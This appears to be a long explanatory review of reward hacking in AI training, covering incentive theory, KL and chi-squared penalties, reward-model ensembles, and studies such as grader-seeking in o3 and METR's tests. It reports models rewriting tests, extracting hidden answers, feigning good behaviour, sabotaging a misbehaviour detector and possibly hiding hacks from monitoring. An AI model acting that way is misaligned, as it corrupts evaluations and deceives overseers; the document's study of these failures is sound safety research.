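Offering a trained model a reward in words doesn't seem to motivate it the way pay motivates a worker. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that an incentive has no effect unless the agent's policy acts on it. In 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks, incentive wording in the prompt made no detectable difference to how often the models succeeded (p = 0.62), although 240 runs may be too few to detect a small effect. Success on the hardest tasks did rise from 60% to 100% when a program allocated computing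 power and similar resources to each task, but that is more like giving a worker better tools than raising her pay.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and picks whichever policy maximizes a proxy reward based on outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions virtually any such reward leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe, meaning results much worse than the designer could expect from a policy chosen in complete ignorance. To avoid this, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about her preferences.

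One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Random changes to the code would probably do little harm, since the agent would need considerable skill even to get a change accepted, so the danger comes from a competent agent. They prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces something valuable. This limit is something like a weak incentive, but a smaller reward would not have the same effect, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximizes it.

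All of this describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to the end and found everything there was to find.

### Training reinforces only what the model tries

Suppose a model has just two possible outputs, an honest one and a hack that pays 1 more. Let p be the probability of the hack and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, which is the number that training adjusts. Raising z slightly increases the average reward at a rate of p(1 − p). If each update follows the expected gradient, then

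dz/dt = p(1 − p), and so dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Time here is the number of updates multiplied by the size of each step, so with a step size of 0.01 it takes 100 updates to make one unit. If the hack starts with probability p, the time it needs to reach one half is

T = 1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p),

which is close to 1/p when p is small.

| Starting probability of the hack | Time to reach one half if it pays 1 more | Time if it pays 0.1 more |
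| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 13 | 133 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 1,082 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 10,128 |
| 0.000001 | about 1 million | about 10 million |

A rare hack takes this long because training can reinforce it only when the model tries it. If the push on z were 1 throughout, even a one-in-a-million hack would reach a probability of one half after about 14 units. The table also shows an average over everything the model might output, while real training works from a sample. In a run of 100,000 answers, a one-in-a-million hack has only about a 10% chance of appearing, and if it doesn't appear, its reward has no effect.

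Cutting the reward to a tenth makes learning ten times slower, which has the same effect as training for a tenth of the time at the full reward. Stopping early can favor honest work over hacks if the honest answer is easier to find, but a smaller reward by itself doesn't. Suppose a model initially gives the right answer to one task 10% of the time, and a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one. On another task, it initially uses a hack 1% of the time, and the hack earns 1 more than honest work. After 50 units of training, the model gives the right answer on the first task about 97% of the time and uses the hack on the second about 2% of the time. By 110 units, it uses the hack more than half the time.

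GRPO weakens this protection by dividing by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. If one answer in a group of 16 is a hack and the other 15 all earn the same lower reward, the hack is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, however small the difference in reward. A hack with a one-in-a-million probability would then take about 260,000 units of training to reach a probability of one half, whether its reward was higher by 1 or by 0.1.

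The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in the training of real models. Early in training, outputs with a high proxy reward tend to be good. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward outputs that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator. The scores of these outputs can depend mostly on surface features such as length or formatting.

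How much protection this gives in practice depends on how likely a model is to try a hack, and the two-output case leaves out two things that make hacks easier to find. Real models use the same parameters for many tasks, so learning to hack one task can make hacks more likely on others. A capable model can also work out a hack by reasoning about how the checker works, instead of finding it by chance. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. Studies he cites disagree on whether they also hack more often. One found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another found the same except for Anthropic's Claude models, and a third found that more capable models hack less.

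Rogero also recounts a harmless case in which the starting behavior was common enough for training to pick up. OpenAI had trained a reward model to favor a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those outputs to train further models, which also came to mention goblins excessively. A smaller reward for nerdiness would probably have slowed the development of this habit without preventing it.

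So the policy that maximizes the reward is as extreme as the argument for "yes" implies. But how close training gets to that policy depends on how long training lasts and which behaviors the model tries, and a developer has some control over both.

### Does a model trained on reward pursue reward?

A commission works by giving a human worker something she wants, so the pressure of the incentive is hard to separate from her own motives. But a model's reward changes its parameters whether or not anything in the model represents the reward.

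In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce what he calls a reward optimizer, an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. He imagines a person training an AI by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were about trash. Later the AI learns that pressing the button itself would make it press the button more in the future, but its training has given it no reason to value that. It might even avoid the button, since an AI that came to care about button presses would stop putting trash away.

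Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing people who care mainly about it.

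He also rejects the theorems that seem to guarantee a reward-maximizing policy, because they assume that the agent explores everything. A person who learned that way would inevitably become addicted to drugs if they were rewarding enough, even if the nearest supply were on the other side of the world. Real agents don't try every action, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a model which understands its situation and chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that tries to do the task, so gradient descent should favor the reward-seeking model over time. He doubted that limited exploration would change this unless the reward matched the task perfectly during training. Steven Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion coincide in the early examples, a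 model may come to care about completing tasks and later avoid situations that would change what it cares about. But he would have claimed only that a trained agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought Byrnes's story plausible if reward and task diverge only in extreme cases, such as when an AI seizes control of its own reward, but less plausible if the reward is always slightly wrong. For example, a model that learns from human ratings can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. This seems to be the best of the replies, because measures are normally slightly wrong everywhere.

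Turner's example also fits language models less well than it fits a robot. The AI in his story learns about trash first and the button afterward. A language model has read a great deal about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about the grader from the start. In 2022, Turner acknowledged that he had not yet analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

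Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to take reward-seeking seriously: it is a simple goal that leads to well-rewarded behavior without unnecessary reasoning. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that reinforcement learning could favor the behavior of a model that wants reward for its own sake, one with a bundle of context-dependent habits, or one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. We therefore can't tell from strong training pressure which motive it has produced.

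Even if Turner is right, models can still game their reward. A coding model can learn to rewrite tests because doing so earned reward, without caring about reward itself. A salesperson who games her commission has no reason to continue once the firm stops paying it, but the model may keep rewriting tests after training, when nobody is rewarding it, because training has already reinforced the behavior.

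### Do current models try to please the grader?

The most direct evidence on motives comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

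The researchers then compared how often each copy used the style. If a model used it 70% of the time when the grader was supposed to like it and 20% when the grader was supposed to dislike it, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

The gap in favor of the grader tended to grow from the early versions of o3 to the late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task that it could not complete without that tool. What the documents said about the grader had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's.

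To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They distinguish reward hacking from trying to please the grader. A model can hack out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, and a model that tries to please the grader can behave well while the grader rewards good behavior.

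This is evidence against Turner's prediction but doesn't refute it. It covers a single training run, and the measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks it to serve some other goal. It also never offers the model reward in place of a finished task, which is how Turner defines the choice. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also favor a role for the grader in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They conclude that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying to understand their test's scorer more than to get the answers.

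### What learning to hack does to a model

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic researchers in 2025 gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals in its reasoning, cooperate with imagined criminals and feign good behavior. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehavior. Training on human feedback fixed its behavior in conversation but not in programming.

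The hints make this weak evidence about how easily models find hacks unaided. In the two-output case, raising a hack's starting probability from one in a million to one in a hundred would cut the time it takes to reach a probability of one half by a factor of more than 9,000. But once the models could find the hacks, reward was enough to make them keep using them, which supports the view that the pressure is strong.

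Another result supports Turner's picture of how reward works. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was allowed, it still learned to hack but developed much less of the other misbehavior. Strict warnings against hacking made the other misbehavior worse. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to associate hacking with breaking rules. Even if that explanation is wrong, the size of the reward can't account for the difference, because the hacks earned their reward either way.

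A later Anthropic study found that hacking spread less widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that in August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated on many kinds of graded tasks. But it did no worse than the ordinary model on tests of ethical behavior that involved no hacking or grading, and it refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

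The two results may differ because the models, environments or prompts differed. But in both cases, the effect of the reward depended on the model's setting. The presence of a grader mattered a great deal for both Hacker Opus and the late versions of o3.

### Cheating on tests in 2026

In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

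METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
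| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement and says that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication.

The result shows that this model learned to look for hacks even though they are hard to find. In that respect it fits the "yes" answer, but METR tested a finished model and did not trace the cheating to its training. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated when cheating earned it nothing during the test, as one would expect if rewards in training had left it with the habit, or if it was trying to satisfy a scorer it believed was there. The problem looks smaller in ordinary coding work, where OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-5.6 found that the model exceeded users' requests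 more often than its predecessor, but still at low absolute rates.

Telling a model not to cheat has had limited success. In an earlier METR test that Rogero cites, a model hacked in 80% of attempts. The rate fell to 70% when the model was asked not to reward hack, but rose to 95% when it was asked to use only methods the task's designer had likely intended.

Models differ widely in how often they hack, which is the best evidence that training on a reward signal is not by its nature the strongest possible incentive. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which ran leading models through 25 scenarios that tempted them to hack. The hacking rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reinforcement learning is now a standard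 part of training such models, so if it inevitably led to hacking, rates this far apart would be surprising. Developers can probably reduce hacking a lot through the tasks they choose, the hacks they block and the training they add afterward.

A low rate can also mean that a model hides its hacks better. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less overt cheating, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

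## Does a penalty for moving away from the starting model work like a weak incentive?

Scaling down every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy does. The developer trains the model to maximize average reward minus the KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient, β. In a simple case, the model then responds to reward exactly as a worker responds to a piece rate of 1/β, so a larger β is a weaker incentive. The resemblance is incomplete because the divergence is not in itself a loss to the developer, and because rare exploits can suddenly become dominant as β falls.

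### The best policy under a penalty

Let π0(y) be the probability that the reference policy produces output y, and let r(y) be the reward for that output. The developer looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β·E[ln(π(y)/π0(y))],

where both averages are over the outputs of π. The second average is the KL divergence, KL(π‖π0). To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

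π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of the reward, the objective becomes

β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence from π* is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the single best policy.

The reward and β appear in π* only as the ratio r/β, so dividing all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call 1/β the "reward strength" in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. If the training algorithm rescales the rewards, as GRPO does, β sets their strength after the rescaling.

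Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward for one is 1 higher than for the other. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the higher-reward answer. With a penalty weight of β = 1, it gives that answer 73% of the time, and with β = 0.5, 88% of the time.

### The same response as a piece rate

The link to pay is clearest if we describe each output by a list of features, a, such as the mechanic's repair work and advice. Suppose these features are normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the reward is p·a. Multiplying this distribution by exp(p·a/β) shifts its mean by Σp/β and leaves its covariance unchanged.

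If a worker's effort a costs her ½aᵀΣ⁻¹a and she earns b for each unit of the measure p·a, she chooses a = bΣp. This choice equals the shift in the model's mean when b = 1/β.

Variation in the reference policy's outputs therefore plays the same role as the ease of a task does for a worker. Changing a feature that already varies a lot between outputs incurs only a small penalty. Correlations between features can produce effort substitution. Suppose two features have equal variances and a correlation of −0.5, and the reward covers only one of them. For each unit that training raises the rewarded feature, the other falls by half a unit, just as the teacher's hours on reasoning did.

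### Why would a developer want a weak incentive?

Unlike a worker's effort, KL divergence needs no compensation, which removes the reason for weak incentives in Baker's model.

Suppose the features vary independently with a variance of 1 (Σ = I) and true value is v·a. The trained policy's average true value is then (v·p)/β. If the angle between v and p is less than 90 degrees, this average grows without limit as β falls, so the developer should remove the penalty however distorted the measure is. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, any training on the measure does harm, so a moderate β is not best in either case.

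A weak incentive can be best if true value bends downward as the model moves away from the reference policy. This is plausible for many features. A slightly longer answer may be more helpful than usual, but one ten times as long probably isn't. If k measures how sharply true value bends, its average change is

V = b(v·p) − ½kb²|p|², with b = 1/β.

For the mechanic's v = (1, 1) and p = (1, −0.5), with k = 1, true value peaks at β = 2.5, where it is 0.1 above the reference policy's. It falls back to the reference policy's level at β = 1.25 and is below it for any smaller β. The curve is the same parabola as the mechanic's, except that the curvature of true value replaces the cost of effort. Too strong an incentive therefore makes the work itself worse, not just too expensive.

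### Overoptimization in experiments

The KL divergence in this example is ½b²|p|². If d is its square root, the formula becomes

V = d(√2·|v|cos θ − kd),

where θ is the angle between the measure and true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve of this shape to real language models. The Gaussian model only illustrates how such a curve could arise. Gao and colleagues found their formula by trying different ones on their data and did not derive it from a model like this.

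"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" studies the stage of optimization at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized language models against a small reward model (the proxy) and tracked the large one's score (the gold score).

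One way to optimize without training is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With g and h as fitted constants, the gold score followed

- d(g − hd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(g − h ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to about 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted after the fact. Under this formula, the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the ratio is about 7.4, so a developer who trains somewhat too long loses less than the best-of-n formula would imply.

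Larger reward models gave higher peaks in the gold score. In reinforcement learning, the initial slope g was almost the same for reward models of every size, while h fell as they grew. Larger reward models therefore seem to have helped mainly by staying accurate further from the reference policy. Increasing the size of the trained model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

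A similar curve appears when developers train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so these data don't establish which shape is correct.

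### Does the penalty work better than stopping early?

A developer can also limit divergence by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues compared runs with different values of β and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They therefore ran their other experiments without a penalty, though they warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

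This result supports weak incentives in general, since limiting the optimization prevented a decline in true quality, but it gives no reason to prefer a penalty to early stopping. With either method, the developer needs some measure of true quality to find the right limit. A measure that is too expensive to use for training can still work, because the developer needs it only for occasional checks.

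In a more recent experiment, the penalty didn't help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on scores from another language model acting as a judge, using no KL penalty and then coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case. A heavier penalty might have prevented it, but would also have left the model less room to learn.

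### Rare exploits appear suddenly

In the Gaussian case, the model's response to reward is smooth, and halving β doubles the shift. A rare exploit behaves differently. If the reference policy uses it with probability π0 and it earns Δ more than any other output, its odds under the best policy are

π0/(1 − π0) × exp(Δ/β).

The table shows how the probabilities of two responses change. One is an exploit that starts at one in a million, and the other is a correct answer, on a different task, that starts at one in ten. Each earns a reward 1 higher than the alternatives on its task.

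| KL coefficient (β) | Probability of the exploit | Probability of the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.0007% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 2% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.07 | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

At β = 0.2, the model has learned the correct answer and almost never uses the exploit, but at β = 0.05 it uses the exploit nearly every time. A developer who lowered β in steps from 0.5 would see steady improvement and have little warning of the switch to the exploit.

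A smaller reward without a penalty would only delay the exploit, but with the penalty set at β = 0.2, the best policy rarely uses the exploit, no matter how long training lasts.

But rarity protects much less under the penalty than when training has to find the exploit by chance. The exploit reaches a probability of one half when β = Δ/ln((1 − π0)/π0), which is 0.145 for an exploit that starts at one in a thousand and 0.072 for one that starts at one in a million. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer therefore only halves this threshold, whereas in the previous section's example it made the exploit take about a thousand times as long to learn. Because learning can be this slow, a real training run may stop well before it reaches π*, and a model trained with β = 0.05 could be safer than the table indicates.

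In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) find the same threshold in a model with many rare bad outputs that an automated judge overrates. They propose correcting the judge instead of weakening the incentive. But experts who label typical outputs from the reference policy will hardly ever see the bad ones. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad output with a combined probability of one in 10,000, and each label corrects only the output it describes. By their formulas, 700,000 labels on typical outputs would almost certainly miss some of the bad kinds, and strong optimization would then favor those. If the developer instead sampled from a distribution that gives extra weight to outputs that optimization might favor, about 1,540 labels would be enough to find all 100 kinds with 95% confidence.

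In experiments on clinical notes and flattering answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that this sampling reduced reward hacking, while labeling ordinary outputs didn't. Their guarantee holds only if the judge is already fairly close to the experts, which a developer usually can't verify.

### When no penalty is heavy enough

The formula for π* works only if the total Z is finite. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that when the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A heavy tail means that the probability of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential.

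A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by behaving almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally producing an output with an enormous reward. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that exceeds a reward of 1 million once in 100,000 outputs gains about 10 in average reward, and its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 10.

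If such extreme rewards are errors, the policy has a very high proxy reward but is no more useful than before. Raising β, the weight on the penalty, doesn't help, because a policy can always gain more reward than the penalty takes away.

Kwa and colleagues get nearly the opposite result when the errors in the reward have light tails. If those errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Weaker incentives would then only reduce the true value the model achieves, as in the linear Gaussian case.

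The independence assumption matters a lot. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average, where it has random errors with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the outputs with the highest rewards are almost all mediocre ones with large positive errors, so selecting for extreme reward gains nothing. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between errors and quality probably explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

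They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, mainly by scoring tens of thousands of outputs. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text with an unusually high reward. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

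A developer can rule out this failure by limiting the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and B, no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(B/β). With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which is why the one-in-a-million exploit stopped at 2%. A checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure has this limit built in. But capping can do harm in some cases, such as Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading system, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if the cap made it look like a moderate one.

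### Penalizing rare outputs more heavily

KL divergence adds little for a rare output because it depends on the logarithm of how much more common that output has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

χ² = E[π(y)/π0(y)] − 1.

If a policy uses an exploit 1% of the time and the starting model uses it one time in a million, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.08, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so a penalty on chi-squared divergence would make that policy unattractive.

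Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy. They prove that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

(1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)),

where the gain in proxy reward is also in standard deviations. If a developer can train a policy for which this bound is positive, its true reward must be higher than the reference policy's. But there may be no such policy, and the developer has to know ρ.

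The bound implies a penalty weight proportional to √(1 − ρ²), so a better proxy justifies a stronger incentive, as in Baker's model. In the linear Gaussian case with Σ = I, the correlation ρ is cos θ, so the weight is proportional to sin θ, which is zero for a perfectly aligned measure and 0.95 for the mechanic's. As noted earlier, a high correlation among ordinary outputs is only weak evidence about unusual ones. The chi-squared penalty deals with this by penalizing unusual outputs very heavily.

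For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in the situations the system reaches as well as changes in its choices. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed each choice but eventually moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

They tested the penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward for the best coefficient for each kind of penalty, where higher is better.

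| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on choices and situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

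Training without a penalty was much worse than not training in every environment. The chi-squared penalty helped a lot in the glucose and robot simulations. The language model wrote a single answer to each prompt, so penalizing situations as well as choices makes no difference there, and the chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the comparison didn't include stopping early. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked the best coefficients using the true reward, which would make any penalty look better than it would in ordinary use.

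In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy for the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation ρ with the proxy. The resulting penalty is also based on the chi-squared divergence, but its weight relative to the proxy reward is √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, which is tan θ in the Gaussian case. The weight is 0.48 at a correlation of 0.9 and 3.2 at a correlation of 0.3. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method in several environments, as one would expect, since their method optimizes for the worst case.

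### How far should a model be allowed to move?

A developer with more preference data can train a more accurate reward model and should be able to use a stronger incentive. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much stronger. In their theoretical model, the highest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

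where M is the number of comparisons in the preference data and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is below ln M, the developer is wasting information. Above that, more divergence can't add to the achievable gain and risks overoptimization. So K should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

This growth is slow. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, only roughly doubles ln M, from 6.4 to 12.6. The developer can then allow about twice as much divergence and expect a gain about 40% larger.

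Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over this range, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. The square root of ln M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, but for the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted about as well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they didn't test whether the formula also works in reinforcement learning.

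### What the penalty costs

The penalty holds back good changes as well as bad ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the neutral answer at 2 and the left-leaning answer at 1. Even if the reward matches these values, training with a penalty weight of β = 1 raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%. Exaggerating the rewards to 3 and 0 raises it to 69%. They prove that, within fixed limits on the reward, the best scheme gives the maximum reward to every answer above a certain quality and the minimum to every answer below it. Exaggerating the rewards strengthens the incentive where the developer trusts the reward, but also increases the damage if the reward is wrong.

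Rare skills are a more serious loss. If the reference policy finds a new method of proof once in a million attempts, and success has a reward of 1, the best policy at β = 0.1 will use the method only 2% of the time. The exploit in the table had the same starting probability and reward, so the penalty limits both equally. A weak incentive of this kind works best when the developer wants to make existing good behavior more common, and worst when training is meant to produce something new.

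Some developers reduce this drawback by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current model. If each round of training reached its best policy, two rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same result as one at β = 0.05. The new method of proof would become nearly universal, but a one-in-a-million exploit would too.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nevertheless find that such resets can improve results. They argue that resets lead training toward policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly, and that the reward tends to be more accurate for such policies. They also penalize steep changes in reward directly, without keeping the model close to any reference policy. In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty, whether the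 reward came from a learned reward model, an automatic checker or a language-model judge. The direct penalty may not help against an exploit that keeps earning high reward when the parameters change, since their theory covers only errors that make the reward change too sharply.

### Who still uses the penalty?

Whether developers currently use a KL penalty depends mainly on where the reward comes from. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, training on a learned reward model still typically includes one, because the model might otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. The reference policy is often the model after it has learned to imitate good answers.

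For tasks with automatic checkers, some developers have dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI. The reasons they give are that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. They warn that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* still trained without a penalty by default, even though a language model supplied the reward.

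Dropping the penalty for automatically checked tasks is reasonable if little bad work goes unnoticed, as was the case when Safelite used piece rates. An automatic checker that compares a number with the known solution to a mathematics problem nearly meets this condition, but one that runs a test suite the model can rewrite does not. Under the theory, the strength of the incentive should depend on how easily the model can raise the score without doing the work. The distinction between learned rewards and automatic checkers captures this only roughly.

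## Does scoring an AI model on many criteria curb reward hacking?

A developer who distrusts a reward can add other rewards instead of weakening that one. In organizations, extra measures limit manipulation if each has to be faked in a different way, and they limit neglect if they capture work that the existing measures miss. Developers have tried four versions of this approach in AI training.

| Method | How the scores combine | Gaming it is meant to stop |
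| --- | --- | --- |
| Several reward models for one goal (an ensemble) | Average, minimum, or average minus a penalty for disagreement | Exploiting the errors of one reward model |
| Separate rewards for separate qualities | Weighted sum | Neglecting a quality that the main reward misses |
| A written checklist (a rubric) that another model grades | Weighted share of criteria met | Winning a vague overall judgment through length or style |
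| Constraints | Each reward counts only up to a threshold | Pushing one reward to an extreme |

Most of these methods have reduced reward hacking or changed its form. They have nearly eliminated it only in experiments where the developer could measure the main goal almost completely, or where the errors in the rewards were largely random.

### Several reward models for one goal

Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using the same data but different random seeds so that each model would make somewhat different mistakes. Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 2, but give another answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 because the last model has a flaw. Both answers average 2. Using the minimum score instead gives the first answer 2 and the second 1, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives them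 2 and 0.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, but they also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate human disagreement. When picking the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles reached a final gold score about 30% higher than a single reward model did with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The gold score never declined when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalizing variance, but it did when they were averaged and the labels were noisy.

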